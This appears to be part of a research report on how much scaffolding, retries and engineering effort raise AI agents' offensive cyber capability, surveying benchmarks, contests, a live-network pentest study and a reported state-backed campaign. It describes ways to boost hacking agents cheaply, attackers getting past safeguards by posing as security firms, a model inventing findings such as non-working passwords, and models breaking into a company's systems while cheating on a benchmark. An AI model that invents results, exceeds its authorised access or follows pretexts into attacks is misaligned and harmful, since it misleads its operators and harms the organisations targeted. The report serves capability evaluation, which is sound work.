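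To compare the effect of changing scaffolds with ordinary variation between runs, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated many of the runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects. On its 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the tasks in the same scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. The scaffolds' average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

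Some pairings of model and scaffold did matter. One model scored 8 to 9 points lower in a scaffold called OpenCode, probably because OpenCode didn't let it continue when a response hit the length limit. Another model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in a minimal scaffold on the hardest tasks, but less than 2 points higher on a larger set. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. A test with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five.

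*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern across 642 tasks, three models and three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. The model and scaffold shares look small because most of the variation in single attempts comes from the task and from luck. If half of all attempts succeed, these shares mean that success rates have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between models and about 3 between scaffolds.

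Costs varied more between scaffolds than success rates did. One model in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for one model. An attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with a cheaper scaffold, so a better scaffold can increase headroom without raising the success rate of a single attempt.

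Much larger gaps appear when a scaffold doesn't suit the tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists results from a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software work and 34% in a general-purpose one. For o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the gap was nearly 48 points. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who had published the lower figure would have missed 54 points that anyone could have gained by repairing the connection.

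Two scaffolds with equal scores might still solve different tasks, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found on some benchmarks. An attacker could then run both and keep any success. Liu and Han tested for this with two models, looking at tasks that one scaffold solved and another didn't in each of two runs. The same scaffold solved the task both times in 5 cases, and a different one solved it the second time in 7. In this small sample, using several scaffolds would have helped about as much as making several attempts with one.

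### Do stronger models have less to gain?

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares scores on a coding benchmark across scaffolds. The scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Scores have less room to differ near 100%, but that explains only part of the narrower range. The odds of success with the best scaffold were 2.3 times those with the worst for the older model, and 1.3 times for the newer ones.

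*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes an automated search that tested ten new scaffolds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 89 command-line tasks. None did better than the original scaffold, which solved 70.8% of the tasks. The paper concludes that stronger models need less scaffolding.

Starace found that the scaffold made little difference to Opus's performance on easy questions but a large difference on hard ones. Kim and colleagues likewise found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Headroom may therefore depend on how difficult the tasks are for the model, as well as how strong the model is. If so, testers can't assume from a small gain on a nearly solved cyber benchmark that the gain will also be small on attacks the model usually fails.

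### Improving a cyber agent before and during an attack

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much someone could improve a cyber agent with a small amount of compute and no outside help. It distinguishes compute used before an attack, to build a generally better agent, from compute used during the attack on a particular target.

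An attacker's options during an attack depend on whether the target can be reset. An attacker who has copied a program can restore it after each failure and try again. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords can't be reset, so earlier mistakes limit later attempts. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt at this kind of target, so an attacker has to make most improvements in advance, perhaps by practising on a replica.

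They tested five ways of improving an agent, with a budget of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

| Method | When the attacker uses it | Possible if the target can't be reset? | What eight GPU-hours allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | During | No | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| Allow more rounds in one attempt | During | Yes | Gains stopped at 40 rounds, after 2.5 hours |
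| Rewrite the prompt after each failure | During | No | Up to 15 attempts |
| Revise the agent's workflow | Before | Yes | About three revisions |
| Train the model on its own successes | Before | Yes | One round of training, taking 7.1 hours |

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, from 2024. The main test was 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a benchmark drawn from a competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of the tasks on average in single attempts of 20 rounds. Within the eight hours, Wei and colleagues raised this score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. The computing cost less than $36, or under a dollar per task.

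Rewriting the prompt helped most. After each failed attempt, the model read the record and wrote advice for the next one. This worked better than simply repeating the task, even though it allowed fewer than half as many attempts on the same budget. Revising the workflow also produced better agents, but progress was erratic because the search used only each version's success rate on practice tasks.

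The fifth method changes the model's weights, so its gains don't strictly count as headroom. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, and it improved on tasks it hadn't seen. Training for twice as long made its solutions less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

The 40% figure applies only to targets that can be reset. It compares one attempt with many, so part of the gain comes from trying again. The two methods that rely on retrying can't be used against a target that allows only one attempt. The tasks were also easy and the model is now old, so the experiment is better evidence of how few resources improvement can take than of how much headroom a current model has.

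### Score against engineering hours

Testers have often plotted success against tokens, but nobody appears to have published a plot of a frozen model's success against engineering hours. Studies at most mention how long the work took. For example, Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to providing such a curve. It tested one frozen open-weight model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, with two attempts at each of 50 bug-fixing tasks. The project was taking in about 20 code changes a day, but the success rate showed no significant upward trend. It averaged 30.5%, and one of the earliest releases scored highest, at 39%. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases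 to 668,000 in the latest ones.

This flat curve shows that months of ordinary product development can fail to raise a model's score, but not what the same engineers would have achieved if they had been aiming for a higher one. Product developers also spend time on security, new features and users' complaints, and Qwen Code's developers weren't trying to get better results from this one frozen model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did find that releases with more new features tended to score higher, though those releases also used more tokens.

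### Scaffolds that AI agents design

Automated search makes the effort easier to measure because AI agents do the engineering. One agent writes a scaffold, tests it with the frozen model, studies the results and writes another. *HarnessFlow* (2026) defines the budget as N attempts at refinement, after which the search keeps the scaffold with the best score on a set of validation tasks. If h_N is that scaffold, the curve to plot is

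C(N) = average score of the frozen model in h_N, on new tasks

A tester can convert N into tokens or money, which is much harder to do with an engineer's experience.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to design scaffolds. A typical search tried about 60 of them in 20 rounds. On a text-classification task, a frozen open-weight model scored 48.6% with the best scaffold from the search, compared with 40.9% with the best one designed by people. Another search produced the highest-scoring scaffold for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of command-line tasks. A third found a mathematics scaffold that raised the scores of five models not used in the search by 4.7 points on average.

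In the classification search, the median scaffold scored 50.0% when the designer could read full records of earlier attempts and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. This may explain the erratic progress in Wei and colleagues' workflow search. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. Older estimates of headroom therefore mostly reflect human effort.

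The gains from searching for a better scaffold differ by benchmark. In *MemoHarness* (2026), success on financial analysis rose from 42.5% to a peak of 65.0% around the eighth and ninth of ten search rounds. On a programming benchmark, the score levelled off almost immediately and then stayed within a band of about 4 points. A tester who measured only the programming benchmark would have concluded that the search added nothing.

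Search can also overstate its gains, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 60 scaffolds were equally good, each was run once on 89 tasks, and a rerun would change the outcome of 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found, the highest score would be about 6 points above the true level. Retesting the winner on new tasks removes this error. *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites an evaluation that found only limited gains on such tasks, and warns that results look too good when the search and the final test share tasks. By the same reasoning, the failed search in *Task-CoEvolve* is stronger evidence than it looks, because ten scaffolds as good as the original would probably have included one that beat it by luck.

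Searching for better scaffolds has produced larger gains on cyber tasks. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its own scaffold while working on one target. After each failure, the model diagnoses what went wrong and writes several edited versions of its instructions, output-reading tools and skill library. The system continues with the most promising versions, for up to 16 attempts in total. The researchers tested four open-weight models on CTFs, simulated break-ins and known software flaws.

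With the scaffold unchanged, going from 4 attempts to 16 raised the success rate by only 1.4 points on average. Using the 16 attempts to revise the scaffold gave a success rate 13.6 points higher than leaving it unchanged, and the gain was between 5 and 39 points in every combination of model and benchmark. As in Li and Shi's programming tests, repeated attempts plateaued because of the scaffold, not the model.

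The comparison counts attempts but not the computing used for diagnosis and rewriting. The method also needs a target that can be reset and a clear sign of success. The scaffold adapts to the task on which it is scored, but the gain still satisfies the earlier rule that a scaffold's builders may not use the test tasks, if we count the whole revision process as the scaffold. That process starts without the answers, and an attacker could apply it to a new target in the same way.

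*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found that results depend more on which model designs the scaffold than on the coding scaffold that model works in. A weak frozen model can therefore gain headroom when a stronger model becomes available to design its scaffold. A halt on training would prevent better designers, but the strongest existing models could keep redesigning scaffolds for themselves and for weaker models.

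## Comparing a tester's agent with specialist-built ones

Testers can use the differences between scaffolds to check their own work. They take an agent made by people who are expert in cyberattack, run it with the same frozen model on the same tasks, and compare the scores. If the tester's agent solves 40% of the tasks and the specialist-built agent solves 60%, the tester missed at least 20 points. In the notation used earlier,

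D = S(specialist) − S(tester), and H(e, t) ≥ D

where e is the effort the specialists spent and t is the date they finished. D is a minimum because another team might do better still. If D is zero or negative, the tester has learned only that these particular specialists found nothing more.

### What has to be equal

D measures the scaffold alone only if both agents use the same model version, reasoning setting, tasks, scoring rule, number of attempts and budget, and run on computers with the same standard tools installed.

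Published results rarely meet all these conditions. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, point out that people who build a new hacking agent often change the model at the same time, so nobody can tell which change raised the score. De Moor and Ziegler (August 2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, reported that GPT-5 had doubled the performance of their company's hacking agent, although OpenAI had found only modest cyber skills in the model. They were comparing GPT-5 with earlier models in the same agent, so the doubling doesn't show how much the scaffold improved GPT-5's performance.

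Unequal budgets are less of a problem, because an attacker can also spend more than the tester did, and the gap is still headroom for one with the larger budget. But if part of the gap comes from extra attempts, the tester could have found that part by running its own agent more times.

### Two low scores that later work overturned

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes finding and exploiting memory flaws in short programs. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. In Meta's test, the model saw a program's source code and had to reply with one input that would break it, without writing out any reasoning or running anything. Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Naptime, let the model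 reason at length, browse the code, run Python and watch the program in a debugger, over as many as 16 steps. The model also had up to 20 separate attempts, each checked automatically.

Glazunov and Brand reported that the top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. Later papers repeat both pairs of figures, but the 0.24 and 0.76 came from different models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 in Naptime and had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand also added a more reliable way of detecting crashes and found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution. Their full results for GPT-4 Turbo on the second group can be used to separate these effects.

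| Set-up | One attempt | 20 attempts | One attempt, easy solution removed | 20 attempts, easy solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.16 | – | 0.12 | – |
| Meta's prompt, better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Better crash detection alone doubled the score. After that, Naptime added only 4 points on a single attempt but 34 over 20 attempts. With the easy solution removed, it added 6 points on a single attempt and 23 over 20. The fairest estimate of what Meta's prompt missed on these tests is therefore 23 points at 20 attempts, less than half the 52 points the headline figures suggest.

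The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 holds up better. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 over 20 attempts with Meta's prompt, but in Naptime it scored 0.71 on one attempt and 1.00 within ten. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score over 20 attempts rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Glazunov and Brand noted that smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence. They also found that their own prompt had held some models back. Adding a sentence that told the model to find a flaw and exploit it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

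Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had a similar result on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level tasks. On the 85 tasks that Palisade could use, GPT-4o solved 30% with one attempt and 50% with ten in a scaffold based on the original design. In the improved scaffold it solved 92% with five attempts, a gain of 42 points over the older design with half as many attempts. Palisade's researchers later summarised the result as GPT-4o going from 40% to 92% in five weeks of work, but *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), the original account, attributes the 40% to a different model, GPT-4, on all 100 tasks.

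Turtayev and colleagues made simple changes to the older scaffold, which allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five, and cut each output to 500 characters. They kept the whole record, allowed longer outputs and 30 turns, installed common security tools, and had the model reason before each action and make a plan partway through. Their best version, which used a second model for planning, solved 81 tasks. When they removed one improvement at a time, dropping a feature that kept the model's commands in a valid format caused the largest loss, eight tasks, while returning to ten turns reduced the total by four.

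They also plotted their score against weeks of work. This is close to the missing curve of score against engineering hours, although they added the second model during those weeks.

### What contests show about effort

A tester can also pay outsiders to do the elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests in which Palisade did this in March 2025. The first lasted 48 hours and had a $7,500 prize pool. Human teams and AI agents attempted the same 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Palisade chose the difficulty expecting its own agent from the InterCode project to solve about half of them.

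That agent solved 14, while four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Palisade's forecast was therefore much too low, but the gap between 14 and 19 doesn't measure scaffolding alone, because the agents didn't all use the same model.

One of the four leading agents came from a participant who had spent 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds. Another was CAI, from the company Alias Robotics, which had spent about 500 hours on its design. A third was just Claude Code with a prompt for CTFs. These scores are too close to the maximum to show whether the hundreds of extra hours helped, since an agent that solves 19 of 20 challenges can solve only one more. With a score of 19 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is also wide, from 75% to 99.9%. The 17-hour and 500-hour agents could have scored very differently on harder challenges.

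The second contest, a week later, had 62 challenges and was much harder. CAI solved 20, while Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had tied with CAI in the first contest, solved five. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the challenges required interacting with a remote machine, and that Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold for that. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent could have worked on the other 20 or so locally.

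The 17-hour entrant didn't take part in the second contest, so nobody compared 17 hours of work with 500 on the tasks where the difference might have mattered. Most plausibly, the first few days of work bring large gains, and later gains depend on whether the tasks need something the scaffold still lacks. A connection to remote machines probably takes much less than 500 hours to build, so CAI's lead doesn't show how much all of its builders' work improved its results.

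*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), written by CAI's builders, reports CAI's results in five contests that year, including Palisade's two. Its clearest success was in the Neurogrid contest, where it placed first among 155 AI teams, captured 41 of 45 flags (the hidden strings) and won $50,000. The report also emphasises CAI's peak ranks in contests it didn't win. In Palisade's second contest, CAI was 22nd after three hours and finished 859th out of 8,129 teams. In a contest on industrial systems, it led after seven to eight hours and finished sixth.

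The builders attribute these falls to pausing the agent, after three hours in the first case and after 24 of 48 hours in the second. That explanation is incomplete for the industrial contest, because CAI had stopped scoring at about hour 20 and had failed to solve the two remaining challenges.

These results also can't give a headroom figure for any one model, because CAI switched between Alias Robotics' own model and others, such as Claude Opus 4.5. But they show that a small company could build a system that beat most human teams in these contests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues themselves warn that optimising for contests may produce agents that capture flags well but lack broader security skills.

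### On a live network

CTFs may not show the benefits of a specialist scaffold. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines, while the university's IT staff watched for problems. The researchers scored each valid finding by its severity and technical difficulty and added up the points. They built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, for long jobs of this kind. Its supervisor gives work to sub-agents with custom prompts, keeps notes from one session to the next, and has each finding checked before submitting it.

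Three scaffolds that used GPT-5 submitted findings:

| Scaffold | Score on the network | Valid findings | Running time | Success rate on Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | First 10 hours counted | 48.6% |
| Codex (general coding agent) | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | Under 20 minutes | – |
| CyAgent (simple research agent) | 19.4 | 4 of 5 | Just under 2 hours | 45.9% |

GPT-5 beat five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS and two when it ran in Codex, but it scored below all ten when it ran in CyAgent. A second version of ARTEMIS, which combined several companies' models, scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten.

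ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent on the network but less than 3 percentage points higher on the CTFs in Cybench, and Lin and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to chance. They explain that ARTEMIS mainly helps the model plan and carry out long, complicated work and gives it no new security knowledge. A tester who compared the two scaffolds only on CTFs would have concluded that the simpler one, CyAgent, missed almost none of the model's capability.

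The size of the gap on the network is uncertain. Six valid findings against four is a small difference, and a single critical flaw earned eight points for severity alone. The running times also differed greatly. Codex finished so quickly that someone could have run it 30 times in ten hours, which might have turned up more flaws. But keeping a model working for ten hours is part of what a good scaffold is for.

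Two other scaffolds, Claude Code and a specialist agent called MAPTA, found nothing because their models refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals, so the two failures reflect safeguards rather than headroom.

Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that the professionals had found but ARTEMIS, the specialist scaffold, had missed, and gave the agent hints of varying detail. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint, and for one flaw the name of the machine was enough. The model could exploit the flaws but often failed to notice them unaided, so a scaffold that searched more carefully might have scored higher with the same model.

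### Specialist scaffolds against general coding agents

General coding agents already run programs, read the results and try again, which is much of what Naptime added in 2024. Dhakal and colleagues measured how much specialists still add, using 104 practice websites with planted flaws. They ran Codex with no added security features and compared its score with the published scores of two specialist agents that used the same or nearly the same model.

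| Model | Specialist agent's score | Codex, average of two runs | Gap | Tasks Codex solved in at least one of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.9% (MAPTA) | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

The gaps are much smaller than those from 2024, and the second could be due to chance. Codex solved 22 of the tasks in only one of its two GPT-5 runs. If the specialist agents vary as much between runs and each score comes from a single run, each gap has a standard error of about 4 points. The 9.6-point gap would then be fairly good evidence of a real difference, and the 5.2-point gap weak evidence.

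Running Codex twice solved at least as many tasks as running the specialist agent once. With GPT-5, two runs of Codex cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA, so an attacker who can retry might use a specialist scaffold mainly to save money. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary programming. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while token use per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

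The size of the gap also depends on the tester's own agent. With GPT-5, a simpler coding agent called Pi averaged 50%, so a tester who used Pi would have measured a gap of 27 points to MAPTA instead of 9.6. Both figures are correct, but each measures what a different tester would have missed. Adapting a scaffold to the subject doesn't necessarily improve it. Adding security instructions to Codex lowered its average score by 9 points with one prompt and 6 with the other.

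Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun the specialist agents, and they had to repair about 40 of the practice websites before using them. The specialist agents may therefore have attempted slightly different tasks.

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct comparison by Alias Robotics, which ran one fixed model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15, and the company's own agent, CAI, solved seven. CAI had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per run, which may explain much of the difference, and some totals in the text don't match the main table. Still, a tester who had used CAI as the specialist-built agent for comparison would have found no headroom in Claude Code's result. Several scaffolds working in parallel and sharing notes solved 19 tasks. Testers should compare their agent with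 the best of several strong agents, whether or not security specialists built them.

### From a gap to a forecast

Researchers at the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, used the gap between simple and well-developed scaffolds in a forecast (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and it fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The best public agent known to use that model had a more elaborate scaffold and fixed 62.2%. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If both scores came from the same version, the simple scaffold missed at least 29 percentage points.

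They then made two forecasts for each benchmark. The low-elicitation forecast used only scores from their simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast added the best public results. Both assumed that a leading model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, rises in a straight line over time:

rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × rating + b)))

The researchers fitted the constants to past models. The second formula is a logistic curve that turns a rating into a benchmark score.

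| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | 90% with low elicitation | 90% with high elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

Headroom can be expressed as months of progress in models. Better elicitation was worth about 22 months on SWE-bench Verified and about six on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap is smaller for Cybench because people had put much less work into agents for it. A small gap between public agents can therefore mean either that little headroom exists or that few people have looked for it.

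The forecasts were uncertain: the 95% range for the high-elicitation Cybench date spanned three years. They also left out the gains from letting models work for longer, and the researchers warned that this could make the forecasts too cautious. The low-elicitation forecast for Cybench does seem to have been too slow, since a cheap open-weight model solved 86% of a set of Cybench challenges in the 2026 tests described earlier.

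### What pushes the estimate up or down

Choosing the best of many agents biases the estimate upwards because the top score is partly luck, as it is in an automated search for scaffolds. Suppose seven agents each have an 80% chance of solving each of 20 challenges. The best score will average 91%, so a tester would see 11 points of headroom that no single agent could reliably reproduce. Luck matters less with more tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and if 20 equally good agents had true success rates near 62%, the best would score only about 4 points too high on average. An attacker who can run all seven agents and keep any success does gain from their variety, but e should then include the cost of running all seven.

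Tuning an agent to the benchmark also biases the estimate upward. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models equipped with Incalmo, a specialist toolkit, fully took over five of ten simulated networks and partly took over four more. Without it, they failed almost completely. But Incalmo's builders had designed some of its tools with those networks in mind. When Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo on the university network, it stalled while surveying the machines and found nothing. They attribute this to its rigid plan of tasks.

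The InterCode result should be treated with the same caution. Palisade improved its scaffold by studying failures on the tasks it then used for scoring, for example by installing the tools the model had tried to use. The definition of headroom given at the start excludes such scores. Most of Palisade's changes were general enough to help on other tasks, so the true gain is probably large, but 42 points may overstate it.

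Leaked solutions inflate the specialist's score, but they can make the gap between the two agents' scores either too large or too small. If only the specialist's agent can search the web for published answers, the gap is too large. If the model learned the answers in training, both agents benefit, and the gap may shrink because the tester's agent has less room to improve. Turtayev and colleagues checked for this by asking an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns, which may only mean that those tasks were easy. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random string in every website before each run, so a model couldn't recite a memorised string, though it could still remember how to break into the site. Newer models may also look for answers on their own. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI models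 that broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark.

Benchmarks that are too easy make the estimate too low, as in Palisade's first contest. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites Stanford researchers' warning that models now saturate difficult tests within months. Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 already solves 92.3% of the 104 practice websites, so even a perfect specialist agent would score only 7.7 points higher.

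The estimate is also too low because companies and states don't publish all their results. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI to its first contest, and none accepted. Petrov and Volkov suggest that such companies already have customers or other ways to prove their skill. CAI's builders entered without an invitation, so the contest measured the firms that wanted publicity. Alias Robotics says law-enforcement and state bodies in several parts of Europe use the model from its five-scaffold test, but those users don't publish their results.

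Some of the strongest systems also use models that outsiders can't test. OpenAI offers its specially trained cybersecurity models only for authorised work, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Results from such models wouldn't count as headroom for an ordinary model, but the scaffolds and methods that their users develop might work with ordinary models too. Testers can use new tasks to correct for luck and tuning, but they still can't find out how well an agent would score if its owners keep it private.

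## How laboratory results differ from real use

Outsiders sometimes learn how well a private agent works when its owners use it on a real target and get caught. The results can be better or worse than laboratory scores. An attacker may do better than a tester by taking more time, getting help from skilled people and choosing among many targets. But the attacker may also do worse, because real companies have defenders and AI providers have safeguards.

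| | In a typical test | In a real attack | Likely effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours or days | Weeks or months | Higher |
| Human help | None | People can take over the hard steps | Higher |
| Targets | One fixed network | Many, and the attacker can pick the weakest | Higher |
| Internet access | Often restricted | Open | Higher |
| Safeguards | Often switched off | Active on companies' services | Lower |
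| Defenders | Usually none | May notice and respond | Lower |
| Proof of success | Clear, such as a hidden string | Often uncertain | Lower |
| Autonomy | The agent works to the end alone | People may interrupt it or ask for less | Lower |

These differences don't cancel out in any predictable way, because their sizes depend on the attacker and the target.

### Advantages that attackers have

A little human help at the hardest steps of an attack can greatly raise a model's success rate. Suppose that an attack has ten steps, and that a model succeeds 98% of the time at each of eight steps and half the time at each of the other two. On its own, it finishes the attack in about 21% of attempts. If an experienced person takes over at the two hard steps and succeeds 95% of the time at each, the figure rises to about 77%. That help might take only a few minutes, but a test of the agent alone would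 not measure its effect.

Attackers who don't care which organisation they break into can also try many at once. If an agent has a 10% chance of success against each of 30 independent targets, it has a 96% chance of breaking into at least one. A laboratory that tested the same agent on one network would correctly report 10%.

### A state-backed campaign in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a first-hand account of an attack that combined these advantages. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

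The attackers built their own scaffold around Claude Code. It divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate copies of the model, and tracked progress across sessions spanning several days. Its design resembles that of ARTEMIS, the scaffold that did well on the university network. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the attackers mainly wrote code to connect them to the model. A group with no new hacking tools could therefore have built something similar.

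Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the speed, number and pattern of requests. People chose the targets and started each campaign. They also approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take.

Two examples in the report give times for individual stages. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes. Human work therefore took up about 1% to 14% of the time in these stages. Building the scaffold probably took more human time, which these figures don't include.

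If the 10–20% refers to the hours the work would have taken people, each operator could run five to ten times as many attacks as before. But the model wouldn't necessarily have achieved 80–90% as much alone, because a decision that takes a person a minute, such as choosing a badly defended target, may determine whether the attack succeeds.

Even with the attackers' scaffold, Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check every claimed result, and Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The share of the work done by humans in this campaign may be a poor guide to newer models, because agents have since completed attacks on much harder simulated networks without human help.

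Nobody can calculate headroom from this case, because that would require a laboratory score for the same version of Claude on comparable targets. The success rate also depends on how well the victims defended themselves and how the attackers chose them. Anthropic could see only the use of its own models, and its report would not include a campaign it never noticed. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no records with an AI company.

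There have been other cases of misuse besides this campaign. A public catalogue of malware research links more than 30 of Anthropic's threat-group labels to another of the company's reports, *Countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. That count alone doesn't show how many of the groups attacked networks or how much of the work AI did.

### Why real attacks can fall short

Tests can also make an attack look easier than it would be in practice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways the test differed from a real attack.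 The model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, so cost was hardly an obstacle. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

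#### Safeguards

Safeguards reduce what a member of the public can get from a model, but they work only while a company controls access. In the espionage campaign, safeguards delayed the attackers but did not stop them. The attackers pretended to work for legitimate security firms, and Claude accepted the tasks as defensive testing.

Attackers can also use open-weight models and remove their safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Someone who can't get past a company's safeguards may therefore need to wait only a few months for an open-weight model of similar ability. A halt on training that also covered open-weight models would keep them from catching up, unless someone stole the closed models' weights.

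#### Defenders and detection

Another failed attempt costs a tester only computing time. On a real network, it may also alert someone. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure leads with probability d to detection, which ends the attack. The chance of succeeding before detection is

P = p / (p + d − p × d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p) and each failure has a 10% chance of being detected and ending the attack (d), the overall chance of success (P) is about 34%, even with unlimited attempts. In a laboratory without detection, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. If every failure ends the attack, as with a target that cannot be reset, d is 1 and P equals p.

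On an inference scaling curve, a longer run can only raise the test score, but in a real attack it also gives defenders more activity to notice. Anthropic eventually detected the espionage campaign because of its sustained activity. The company banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days and notified the affected organisations. Real victims can also repair the weakness that let an attacker in, whereas a practice network stays the same for every run.

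Detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time. A fast agent might finish before a person reads the alert, and a company without a security team may not see the alert at all. The laboratory assumption that nobody is defending the system is therefore fairly realistic for some small organisations but badly wrong for a well-guarded bank.

#### Uncertain success

An attacker doesn't always get the clear feedback that a CTF gives, so an agent may misjudge whether an attack has worked.

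Errors of this kind can waste a large token budget. An agent that wrongly concludes it has finished will stop early, so extra tokens will not help, while one that trusts a false result may spend hours trying to build on it. In the espionage campaign, people checked the agent's results, which is one reason a small share of human work can matter so much.

### What people ask agents to do

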